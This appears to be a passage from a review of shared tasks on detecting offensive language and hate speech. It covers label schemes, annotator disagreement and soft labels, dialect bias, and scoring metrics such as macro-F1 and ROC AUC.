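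The organisers later narrowed the definition. *SOLID* (2020), a paper on a follow-up dataset, describes the class as "Hate speech targeting a group of people" and no longer includes political affiliation among the listed characteristics. The 2019 tweets kept their original labels, so a researcher who interpreted those labels using the newer definition would mistake insults to liberals and conservatives for hate speech.

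OffensEval put threats in the same class as insults, so "I know where you live" and "You clown" could receive identical labels at all three levels of its scheme.

### Scores at each level

About 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results, according to the overview paper, *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019). The organisers treated each level as a separate subtask and scored it by macro-F1.

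| Level | Teams | Best macro-F1 | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 104 | 0.829 | 0.42 |
| Targeted or not | 76 | 0.755 | 0.47 |
| Individual, group or other | 66 | 0.660 | 0.21 |

Fewer teams entered the third level, and the best score there was much lower. However, the third level had three classes instead of two, which gives a system more ways to be wrong, and its best team beat the trivial baseline by a wider margin than the winner of the first level did. The lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the systems were worse at the third level.

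Much of the difficulty came from the "other" class. The organisers' two neural baselines scored zero on it, which the organisers attributed to its mix of targets and its small training set of 395 examples. A system that scores zero on one of three classes can't exceed a macro-F1 of 0.667, even if it is perfect on the remaining two.

The third level was also narrower than its name suggests, because systems received only tweets that annotators had already judged to be targeted insults or threats. Of these 213 tweets, 78 were aimed at groups. A score of 0.660 therefore measures how well a system sorts known insults and threats by target, not how well it would find attacks on groups among ordinary tweets.

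### A keyword filter in first place

The team that won the second level used hand-written rules and word lists, and finished ahead of teams with large neural networks. *jhan014 at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Han, Wu and Liu, 2019) describes the system, which adds up points for offensive words and gives more weight to those connected with other offensive words or the symbols @ and #. It uses cues such as "him", "her" and "them" to recognise targets. The same team came 76th at the first level.

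The winning system's success suggests that grammar is a good clue to whether an offensive tweet has a target. A tweet that contains an insult and "him" is usually about somebody. But the test set had only 27 untargeted tweets. The system classified 211 of the 213 targeted tweets correctly and won despite getting only 11 of the untargeted ones right. If it had missed one more untargeted tweet, its score would have fallen from 0.755 to about 0.735, below the runner-up's 0.739. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that word lists are better than neural networks for this problem.

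### How much of "offensive" was swearing

Word lists also did fairly well at the first level, separating offensive from inoffensive tweets. Pedersen (2019), in *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6*, reports that his best system for this was a blacklist. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, used a different list, of 861 words, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.722, above the organisers' support vector machine (0.69) but well below the winner (0.829).

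They then reread the offensive tweets. Of the 4,400 in the training set, 2,901 (66%) contained a profanity or slur. When they counted only "abusive" language, which they defined as language someone uses to insult or offend another person or group, 1,651 of the 4,400 (38%) no longer qualified. One of these used a rude word to tell somebody that the writer missed them. The share is this high partly because the researchers classed a tweet as not abusive whenever they needed more context to decide. They also disagreed with the original annotators about targets, judging 194 of the 524 "untargeted" training tweets to be abusive, which by their definition means that the tweets did have a target.

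Caselli and colleagues then trained BERT on the same tweets with each set of labels and tested it on HatEval's English data. It scored 0.528 with OffensEval's labels and 0.591 with the new ones. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so this is fairly direct evidence that a broad class full of swearing is poor training data for detecting hate speech. Oddly, the model scored lowest, at 0.514, when trained on HatEval's own training set.

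The researchers also warned that treating every profanity as offensive can misrepresent communities where such words are ordinary. *OffensEval 2023* (Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such competitions, mentions a Spanish task at IberLEF 2021 that avoided this problem with a class for posts that contain expletives but are not offensive.

### Target and explicitness

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of sorting abuse by target. It noted that researchers' guidelines contradicted one another, with some messages counted as hate speech in one dataset and as merely offensive in another. It argued that most of the differences come down to whether the abuse is directed at a specific person or entity or generalises about a category of people, and whether it is explicit or implicit.

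"Get lost, you idiot" is directed and explicit. Sarcastically praising someone's intelligence after they give a silly answer is directed and implicit. "Immigrants are vermin" is generalised and explicit, and "Send them all back home" is generalised and implicit, since the reader has to work out who "them" refers to.

Waseem and colleagues expected annotators to agree more easily about directed abuse because it has an identifiable victim. They pointed to 93% agreement in a study of cyberbullying, against kappa values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. This evidence is suggestive at best, because percentage agreement and kappa are not comparable. They thought dictionaries could work well for explicit abuse, but that implicit abuse would need annotators with specialist knowledge and perhaps information beyond the text, such as who was speaking to whom.

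OffensEval's organisers classified attacks by target but put veiled and direct attacks in the same class. The leaderboard therefore could not show whether a high-scoring system recognised anything beyond obvious insults. Caselli and colleagues' relabelling of the tweets allows a rough check. Their BERT classifier correctly labelled 51% of the explicitly abusive tweets in the test set but only 10% of the implicitly abusive ones.

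### Six schemes compared

Other organisers divided harmful language differently. The last two columns of the table show where each scheme puts swearing aimed at nobody and where it puts hate speech.

| Competition | Classes | Swearing at nobody | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC 2018 | Non-aggressive, covertly aggressive, overtly aggressive | No class | No class; either kind of aggression |
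| GermEval 2018 | Offensive or not; then profanity, insult or abuse | Profanity | No class; "abuse" is closest |
| Jigsaw 2018 | Toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate; several may apply | Obscene | Identity hate |
| OffensEval 2019 | Offensive or not; targeted or not; individual, group or other | Untargeted | No class; mostly "group" |
| HASOC 2019 | Harmful or not; then hate speech, offensive or profanity | Profanity | Hate speech |
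| EDOS 2023 | Sexist or not; then four categories; then 11 finer types | No class | No class; covers sexism only |

Unlike OffensEval's, TRAC's scheme classified posts by how openly aggressive they were and ignored the target. TRAC's organisers described covert aggression as an indirect attack, often made through insincere politeness.

GermEval and HASOC separated profanity from more harmful language only in their second subtask. In the yes-or-no subtask, systems had to put swearing and hate speech in the same class. Jigsaw let labels overlap, so a comment could be both a threat and identity hate, but it gave participants only the names of its six labels, without definitions. It is hard to know how annotators distinguished "toxic" from "severe toxic".

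EDOS, at SemEval-2023, covered only sexism, but in much more detail. Its 20,000 comments came from Reddit and Gab, a social network. The four categories were threats (including plans and incitement to harm), derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion. These were divided into 11 types, which included threats of harm and descriptive attacks. The scheme can show, for example, that a system recognises threats against women and misses prejudiced discussion, but it does not cover racism.

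A scheme with many classes may still miss some kinds of harmful language. *Trawling for Trolling* (2020) argues that popular datasets largely ignore trolling, which it describes as disruptive or inflammatory content and mild insults, often with an undercurrent of humour. The paper found existing schemes either too coarse to separate kinds of offensive content or too focused on subcategories of hate speech.

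### Whether the classes match

Researchers could combine the datasets if "toxic", "aggressive" and "offensive" meant the same thing. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) examined whether they do in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, using six English datasets, including those from Jigsaw's first contest, TRAC, HatEval and AMI (the misogyny task) but not OffensEval's.

They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. They averaged these lists over the words of each message, then over all the messages in a class. This gave them a single point for each class, so they could measure the distances between classes.

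Some classes with the same name were close together. HatEval's hate speech class was near the one in a 2017 Twitter dataset by Thomas Davidson and colleagues. But TRAC's aggression was not close to Jigsaw's toxicity, although both are supposed to be umbrella terms for bad behaviour online. The sexism class in Waseem and Hovy's Twitter dataset was nearer to Jigsaw's toxicity than to AMI's misogyny. Within Jigsaw's data, "insult" and "obscene" were barely distinguishable.

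An average of word meanings reflects topic and style as well as the type of abuse. Jigsaw's classes may resemble one another only because all the comments come from Wikipedia. The racism class in Waseem and Hovy's data was the most uniform in the study, and nearly all of it came from a single account.

In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Jigsaw's Perspective classifier on each class, mixed with harmless messages from the same dataset. The classifier had a higher F1 on Davidson's offensive and hateful tweets than on the toxic comments in Jigsaw's own contest data. Prevalence alone could explain the difference, because around 83% of Davidson's tweets were offensive or hateful, while only about 10% of Jigsaw's comments were toxic. A system that flagged everything would have an F1 of roughly 0.91 on Davidson's data and 0.18 on Jigsaw's.

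The TRAC result is more informative because Perspective did even worse there, although 58% of the posts were aggressive and such a high share should have helped its F1. It had particular trouble with covert aggression. "Aggression" in TRAC seems to have covered language that "toxicity" did not, though unfamiliar vocabulary in the Facebook posts may have contributed to the low score.

Labels were sometimes inconsistent even within one dataset. The researchers considered Jigsaw's other five labels subtypes of toxicity, yet found 301 comments labelled "insult" and 317 labelled "obscene" that were not also labelled "toxic". They recommended that organisers avoid new names for existing concepts and show how any new class relates to older ones.

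### Machine labels and four more languages

OffensEval 2020 used the same label scheme as the 2019 competition, with far more data. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) describes SOLID, a set of 9,089,140 English tweets that the organisers collected by searching for common words such as "the" and "of". Because there were too many tweets to annotate by hand, the organisers trained four types of model on the 2019 tweets and used them to score the new ones. Participants received the models' average confidence for each tweet and a measure of how much the models disagreed, so they could leave out doubtful cases. The scores for all nine million tweets were therefore based on what annotators had judged offensive in 14,100 tweets in 2019.

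The best score for classifying tweets as offensive or not rose from 0.829 to 0.92 in 2020. The test set was probably easier that year, although the organisers suggested that the larger dataset had helped. People had checked the tweets that four models flagged as offensive, but the organisers then added 2,500 tweets that the models had classified as inoffensive, without having anyone label them. These made up 89% of the non-offensive class, and another model was unlikely to misclassify them when four already agreed. The winning team also used only the text of SOLID's tweets, not its labels.

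The 2020 edition also added Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish, each with its own annotators and way of finding posts. The Arabic organisers picked tweets with at least two uses of "ya", a particle for addressing someone. For Danish, men aged 25 to 40 labelled comments from Facebook, Reddit and a newspaper, and the test set had 41 offensive ones. The best scores ranged from 0.81 for Danish to 0.90 for Arabic. These four languages had only the first level, so the competition measured attacks on groups only in English.

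The Turkish data shows how broad the first level is. Its organisers collected tweets without offensive search terms and believed that their sample closely resembled Turkish Twitter. In that sample, 19% of tweets were offensive, whereas the average share of hateful tweets in *HateDay*'s random samples was only 0.7%. The samples differ in language and date, but hardly enough to explain the gap, so most of what the first level counts is not hate speech.

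Researchers kept using the scheme after the last OffensEval. In 2022 HASOC adopted all three levels for Marathi. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) uses the 2019 tweets and cites the dataset's label hierarchy and its use at SemEval as reasons for choosing it.

### Marked passages and conversations

In the Toxic Spans task at SemEval-2021, systems had to mark the toxic parts of a comment instead of labelling the whole comment. In "The article is fine but its author is a moron", a system should mark "moron". The organisers supplied 7,939 comments for training and 2,000 for testing, and 91 teams took part. Marked passages let a moderator see why a system flagged a comment. They suit explicit abuse best, because a sarcastic or insinuating comment may have no particular words to mark.

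In 2021, HASOC's organisers looked beyond single posts and began including conversations in mixed Hindi and English. A reply such as "Exactly right" is harmless alone but not underneath a call for violence. The 2022 task required systems to separate posts that are hateful by themselves from posts that are hateful only in context. OffensEval's annotators had labelled each tweet alone, and its scheme does not make this distinction.

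### Language models and the old labels

For their 2023 survey, Zampieri and colleagues tested six open language models from 2022 and 2023 on the OffensEval test sets without giving them any training examples. They included the competition's definition of offensive language in the prompt and asked for a one-word answer.

| System | 2019 test set, macro-F1 | 2020 English test set, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
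| Best competition entry | 0.829 | 0.920 |
| Flan-T5, the best language model | 0.793 | 0.910 |

RedPajama, the weakest model on the 2019 data, scored 0.267, lower than if it had labelled every tweet inoffensive. Llama 2 scored 0.874 on the 2020 data, and the remaining models scored below 0.75. Flan-T5 was further behind the best teams in Arabic, Greek and Turkish than in English.

All six were small models, far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They may also be too high, since the researchers could not rule out that some models had seen the test tweets during training. The competition teams had the advantage of thousands of labelled examples, from which a system can learn the annotators' habits as well as the written definition. The language models had only the definition, under which a model would have lost points for classifying "Worst damn day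 of my life" as harmless.

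## How majority votes settled disagreement between annotators

Annotators who follow the same label scheme may still label the same text differently. Organisers of shared tasks on abuse usually collected two or three judgments per text and kept the majority label. For OffensEval, two people labelled each tweet, and a third labelled it if they disagreed. HatEval's organisers took a majority vote between the crowdworkers' combined label and the labels of two experts. Teams received one label per tweet, with no indication of whether annotators had disagreed.

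### What a vote corrects and what it hides

A competition needs one official label for each text mainly because of its scoring. To calculate F1, the organisers must count every prediction as right or wrong by comparing it with that label.

Voting also reduces mistakes. If a text has a correct label and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time, the majority of three annotators will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), and the majority of five about 94%.

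By the same arithmetic, majority voting can overrule a minority who notice something that others miss. Suppose 20% of possible annotators recognise a remark as an insult to their group, while the other 80% find it harmless. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it abusive only about 10% of the time, and a majority of five only about 6%. Adding annotators makes the official label more stable but less likely to reflect the minority's view.

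*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes HS-Brexit, a set of 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled every tweet for hate speech. All six agreed on 69% of the tweets. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants labelled the tweet as hate speech and the control group did not. Many of these tweets contained hashtags such as #illegals or #rapists. Since a tie has no majority, the official label was chosen at random, so it represented neither group's opinion. Three people per group are too few to generalise from.

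### Tweets in African American English

African American English (AAE) is a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Outsiders sometimes mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this mistake in two Twitter datasets labelled by crowdworkers. Thomas Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset had about 25,000 tweets, and a 2018 collection had about 100,000. Sap's team estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, using a detector based on geolocated tweets and US census data. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the 2017 data and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the 2018 data.

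Davidson's team had searched for tweets using a list of hate speech terms, which may have brought in an unusual selection of AAE tweets, so the correlations alone don't prove that annotators were unfair.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The classifier trained on the 2017 data flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in English typical of white users. For the 2018 data, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%. These errors were measured against the annotators' own labels, so the classifiers added to any bias already in those labels. When the researchers applied the 2017 classifier to tweets by people who had reported their race, it was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the author was Black.

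An experiment on Mechanical Turk gives more direct evidence about the annotators. Separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, and each group gave five judgments per tweet. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw the likely dialect, and another was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| Extra information | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
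|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. So a crowd's verdict on a tweet depended partly on what the organisers showed next to it. It is less clear which verdict was best, because workers who were thinking about race may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white.

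The problem appeared in more than two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and every classifier flagged AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites both studies as evidence of dialect bias, although their classifiers are now old.

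### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators also differ in their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five had swear words but no slurs. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race, free speech and tradition.

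Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who considered hate speech harmful found them more racist (0.53), and conservatives found them less racist (−0.44). The participants' race made a smaller difference. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

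The links were much weaker for the AAE posts. Racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating the posts as racist, and Black and white participants did not differ in how offensive they found the posts, which surprised the researchers. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservatives in this study did rate AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but some of these posts also contained vulgar words.

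These findings suggest that recruiting annotators of different races would not be enough to balance a panel. A racially mixed panel of conservatives might judge anti-Black posts more leniently than an all-white panel of liberals. Organisers would also have to ask about annotators' attitudes, as Sap and colleagues recommend.

The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Jigsaw's Perspective classifier. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call this part a pilot study.

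### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

The 641 participants gave their own opinions, whereas many dataset creators have asked annotators to follow a definition. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation "descriptive" if it invites personal opinions and "prescriptive" if it asks people to apply a written rule.

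Descriptive annotation works like a survey. It shows which texts people disagree about, and researchers can use the range of answers to train or test a model. But the annotators have to represent some population, which may require dozens or even hundreds of people per text. It is also hard to tell whether an annotator in the minority has a different belief or made a mistake.

Prescriptive annotation suits an organisation that has a policy to enforce. If annotators disagree, either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the organisation can correct both. Critics can also read the guidelines and object to them. But whoever decides which belief the guidelines express may ignore the people affected by abuse. Guidelines also can't cover every case, so annotators still need some judgment.

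Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines made annotators agree, but a short definition had no visible benefit. High agreement shows that annotators can apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't prove that the guidelines define hate speech well.

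A majority vote is reasonable for prescriptive data, where it removes errors, but for descriptive data it discards the differences of opinion that the researchers set out to collect. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets in the field fall between the two, because their creators neither encouraged personal opinions nor gave enough guidance to prevent them.

### Scoring against a split vote

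A soft label preserves a split by recording the share of annotators who chose each class. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, the majority label is "hateful" and the soft label is 0.6. One way to compare a system's prediction with this label is cross-entropy, for which lower is better. If *q* is the share of annotators who said "hateful" and *p* is the probability the system gives to that class, then:

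cross-entropy = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Suppose three systems give this post probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 0.45, and anything above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "hateful".

| Predicted probability | Against the majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Right | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Right | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.30 |

If three of five annotators choose a label, a model that gives that label a probability of 0.60 matches their split exactly. Scoring against the majority label treats 0.60 and 0.99 as equally good. Cross-entropy penalises 0.99 heavily because it leaves almost no probability for the two annotators who disagreed, and it rates 0.45 as nearly as good as 0.60. But even 0.60 has a cross-entropy of 0.67, so a dataset with more disagreement produces higher scores. Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences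 between the predicted and actual shares for each class, avoids this problem because a perfect prediction always scores zero.

Five votes are also a small sample. If three of five randomly chosen people find a post hateful, the share of the whole population that would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A soft label from so few people is therefore a very rough estimate of public opinion.

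### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) series of shared tasks introduced this type of scoring to competitions. The first edition, which Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, had five datasets on subjects such as grammar, humour and image recognition, but none on abuse. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted results. Two others said they hadn't been able to develop a new method.

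For each of four datasets, the organisers trained the same model once on majority labels and once on soft labels. Soft labels gave better cross-entropy every time, as expected, but they also raised F1 against the single correct answers by 0.014 to 0.052. The minority votes therefore seem to contain useful information even for someone who wants only one answer, at least on those subjects.

In 2023 all four datasets were about abuse. More than 130 groups registered and about 30 submitted predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues made cross-entropy the main score and reported F1 only as extra information.

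| Dataset | Size | Annotators per text | Full agreement | Best cross-entropy | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit: hate speech | 1,120 tweets | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| ArMIS: misogyny in Arabic | 943 tweets | 3 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| ConvAbuse: abuse in talks with chatbots | 4,050 dialogues | 2 to 8 | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| MD-Agreement: offensive language | 10,753 tweets | 5 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

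The baseline was easy to beat because it predicted the most common class with complete certainty, which cross-entropy penalizes severely when the prediction is wrong. A system that predicted 50% for every text would have scored 0.69 on all four datasets, and the best results on ArMIS and MD-Agreement are fairly modest improvements on that. However, no system could have reached zero, because annotators disagreed. On MD-Agreement, the lowest possible score was roughly 0.34.

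A conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman annotated the tweets in ArMIS for sexism. In one tweet, the writer tells somebody he will unfollow them because their video shows unveiled women. Only one annotator considered this sexist, so the majority label was "not sexist".

The organisers also checked how well 14 of the best systems predicted majority labels. On texts where the annotators were almost evenly divided, the systems were wrong 46% of the time, little better than chance. Ordinary leaderboards give these texts the same weight as any others, so luck probably decides some of the smaller differences between teams. The F1 and cross-entropy rankings were still fairly similar overall, but one team that had ignored disagreement in training ranked six places lower on cross-entropy.

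The 2025 edition, in which 15 teams took part, moved from abuse to sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*) replaced cross-entropy scoring with Manhattan distance and, for rating scales, a measure that penalises small errors less than large ones. They also added a task in which systems had to predict each annotator's answer.

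Predicting individual annotators' answers proved hard when there were many annotators. On the irony dataset, which had 506, the winning system got 28.9% of answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than this baseline. On the paraphrase dataset, which had only four annotators, the best system's average error was 0.08 of the rating scale, compared with 0.36 for the baseline.

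The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, however, got better results by using nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition couldn't test whether a system can predict a new annotator's views.

### EXIST and its two leaderboards

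EXIST, the series on sexism, has used soft labels alongside majority labels since 2023. Teams can submit probabilities, definite answers or both, and the organisers rank the two types separately. The 2023 dataset, which they used again in 2025, contains 10,034 tweets. A tweet gets a definite label of "sexist" or "not sexist" only if at least four of six annotators agree, so one with a three-three split counts only in the soft ranking. For the type of sexism, two votes are enough, and a tweet can have several types.

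*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) reports 873 submissions from 114 teams, covering tweets, memes and TikTok videos. The official soft score compares a system's predicted probabilities with the annotators' votes and gives more weight to unusual levels of agreement. The best system for recognising sexist tweets had a normalised score of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average was 0.49. Of the 65 submissions scored this way on that task, 63 beat a baseline that labelled every tweet "not sexist".

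Most teams still preferred to submit definite answers. For recognising sexist tweets, 87 teams did so, while 30 submitted probabilities. Students labelled the videos in pairs of one man and one woman. With two votes per video, a soft label could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which is a very crude measure of opinion.

In 2026 EXIST dropped the tweets and added recordings of eye movements, heart rate and brain activity from people looking at the memes and videos. The organisers hope to capture reactions that people don't report. They received 1,306 submissions from 122 teams, and 40% of the submissions contained probabilities, up from 33% in 2025. Soft labels probably hadn't become more popular, because the 2025 figure excluding tweets was already 41%.

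### When there has to be one decision

A practical objection to preserving annotators' disagreement is that a platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and a court has to decide whether it broke the law. Neither can act on the information that 60% of annotators found it hateful. Users can also reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) therefore recommends prescriptive annotation for content moderation, and Röttger and colleagues use social media companies as their main example of who needs it.

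This is a good argument for written rules and trained annotators, but a weaker one for the usual majority vote. Crowdworkers who receive only a short definition vote according to their personal opinions, so the resulting labels don't follow any consistent policy.

A platform can also turn a soft prediction into a single decision by choosing a threshold. It might remove posts that at least 80% of people are predicted to call hateful, and send those between 40% and 80% to a moderator. For threats against a small group, it might choose a lower threshold or give more weight to that group's judgments. Röttger and colleagues mention a method called jury learning, which predicts how a panel with a chosen mix of backgrounds would judge a post. The platform would still have to choose the panel and defend that choice to its users. Whoever recruits crowdworkers for a majority vote makes much the same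 choice, usually without announcing it.

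## How scores and leaderboards ranked systems

Most organisers ranked systems against a single set of labels. SemEval tasks usually used macro-F1 as the score, while Jigsaw's Kaggle contests mainly used ROC AUC. The choice of score determined which mistakes could lower a team's position on the leaderboard.

### Macro-F1 on OffensEval's test set

For any class, let *a* be the number of texts that a system correctly assigns to it, *b* the number it wrongly assigns to it, and *m* the number it misses. Precision is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and recall is *a*/(*a* + *m*). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

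F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *m*)

OffensEval's 2019 test set had 620 inoffensive and 240 offensive tweets. The table shows the scores of two trivial systems and an invented one about as good as the competition's best entries.

| System | F1, inoffensive | F1, offensive | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything inoffensive | 1,240/1,480 = 0.84 | 0 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Labels everything offensive | 0 | 480/1,100 = 0.44 | 0.22 | 28% |
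| Flags 170 offensive and 50 inoffensive tweets | 1,140/1,260 = 0.90 | 340/460 = 0.74 | 0.82 | 86% |

Zampieri and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the classes differed so much in size. A system that never flagged anything would score fairly well on accuracy.

Catching one more offensive tweet would raise the invented system's macro-F1 by 0.0017, and making one fewer false alarm would raise it by 0.0012. Missing an offensive tweet therefore lowers the score about 1.4 times as much as flagging a harmless one. This ratio follows from the class sizes and the system's other errors, not from a judgment about which mistake does more damage.

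Macro-F1 also doesn't account for how severe an error is or whom it affects. Missing a death threat lowers the score as much as missing "Worst damn day of my life", and a system whose false alarms all concerned tweets in African American English would score the same as one that spread them evenly. The organisers sent each team a table of its correct and incorrect answers by class, but the table didn't show how severe the errors were or whom they affected.

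### ROC AUC and Jigsaw's first contest

In Jigsaw's 2018 contest, systems had to give every comment a probability for each of six labels. ROC AUC measures how well such scores put comments in order:

AUC = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment

Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives four pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A random ordering would give 0.5 on average.

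Calculating an AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which suits a product like Jigsaw's Perspective classifier, whose users set their own. But the AUC doesn't depend on what share of comments are toxic, so it doesn't show how precision falls when toxic comments are rare. The winning score in 2018 was 0.9886. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, a system with that AUC can catch 80% of toxic comments while flagging 0.9% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 91% on a site where 10% of comments are toxic, but only 48% where 1% are.

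The contest originally scored entries by log loss, also called cross-entropy, and later switched to ROC AUC. According to a participant's account, *Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, Jigsaw dropped log loss because teams were improving their scores by adjusting the probabilities after training. Simply rescaling the probabilities changes log loss but not the order of the comments, so AUC stays the same. The copy of Kaggle's rules in *toxic comments classification* dates the switch to 30 January 2018. The participant's account also says that Jigsaw collected and labelled a new test set and extended the contest by a month because some of the data turned out to be public already.

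The new official score was the average of the six labels' AUCs, so the threat label counted for a sixth of the score, however rare threats were.

The copy of the data in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments that counted towards the score. Another participant's page, *kaggle jigsaw*, gives the number of teams as 4,551.

### Harmless sentences with high toxicity scores

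According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the Perspective classifier had performed well on its test data, and Jigsaw had also checked the annotators' labels. Users then discovered that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms, words that name a social group. Vasserman's Jigsaw presentation, *Conversation—AI*, gives examples from a model that had not been corrected for this. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" had a toxicity score of 0.82, and a one-sentence definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

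Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data was similar, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was:

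0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58%

For "black", the same calculation gives about 11%, close to the average. A system that flagged every comment containing "gay" would have been right more than half the time, so training encouraged the association. The ordinary test set could hardly reveal the problem because, if words were as frequent there as in the training data, only about 160 of its 31,866 comments contained "gay", and fewer than 70 of those were harmless.

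Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]" and filled them with 51 identity terms, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. To correct the model, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, since toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another version with the same number of random passages.

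| Training data | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With passages containing identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 |

These are averages over ten training runs. The correction worked on the templates and barely reduced performance elsewhere. But if a leaderboard had used only the ordinary test set, the original model would have ranked above the corrected one.

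### A score with bias in it

Jigsaw's second contest, Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification (2019), included unintended bias in the official score. The measures came from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which calculates three AUCs for each social group, each comparing different sets of comments.

| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | A low value means |
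|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The system confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Do not mention it | Mention it | The system scores harmless comments about the group too high |
| BNSP AUC | Mention it | Do not mention it | The system scores toxic comments about the group too low |

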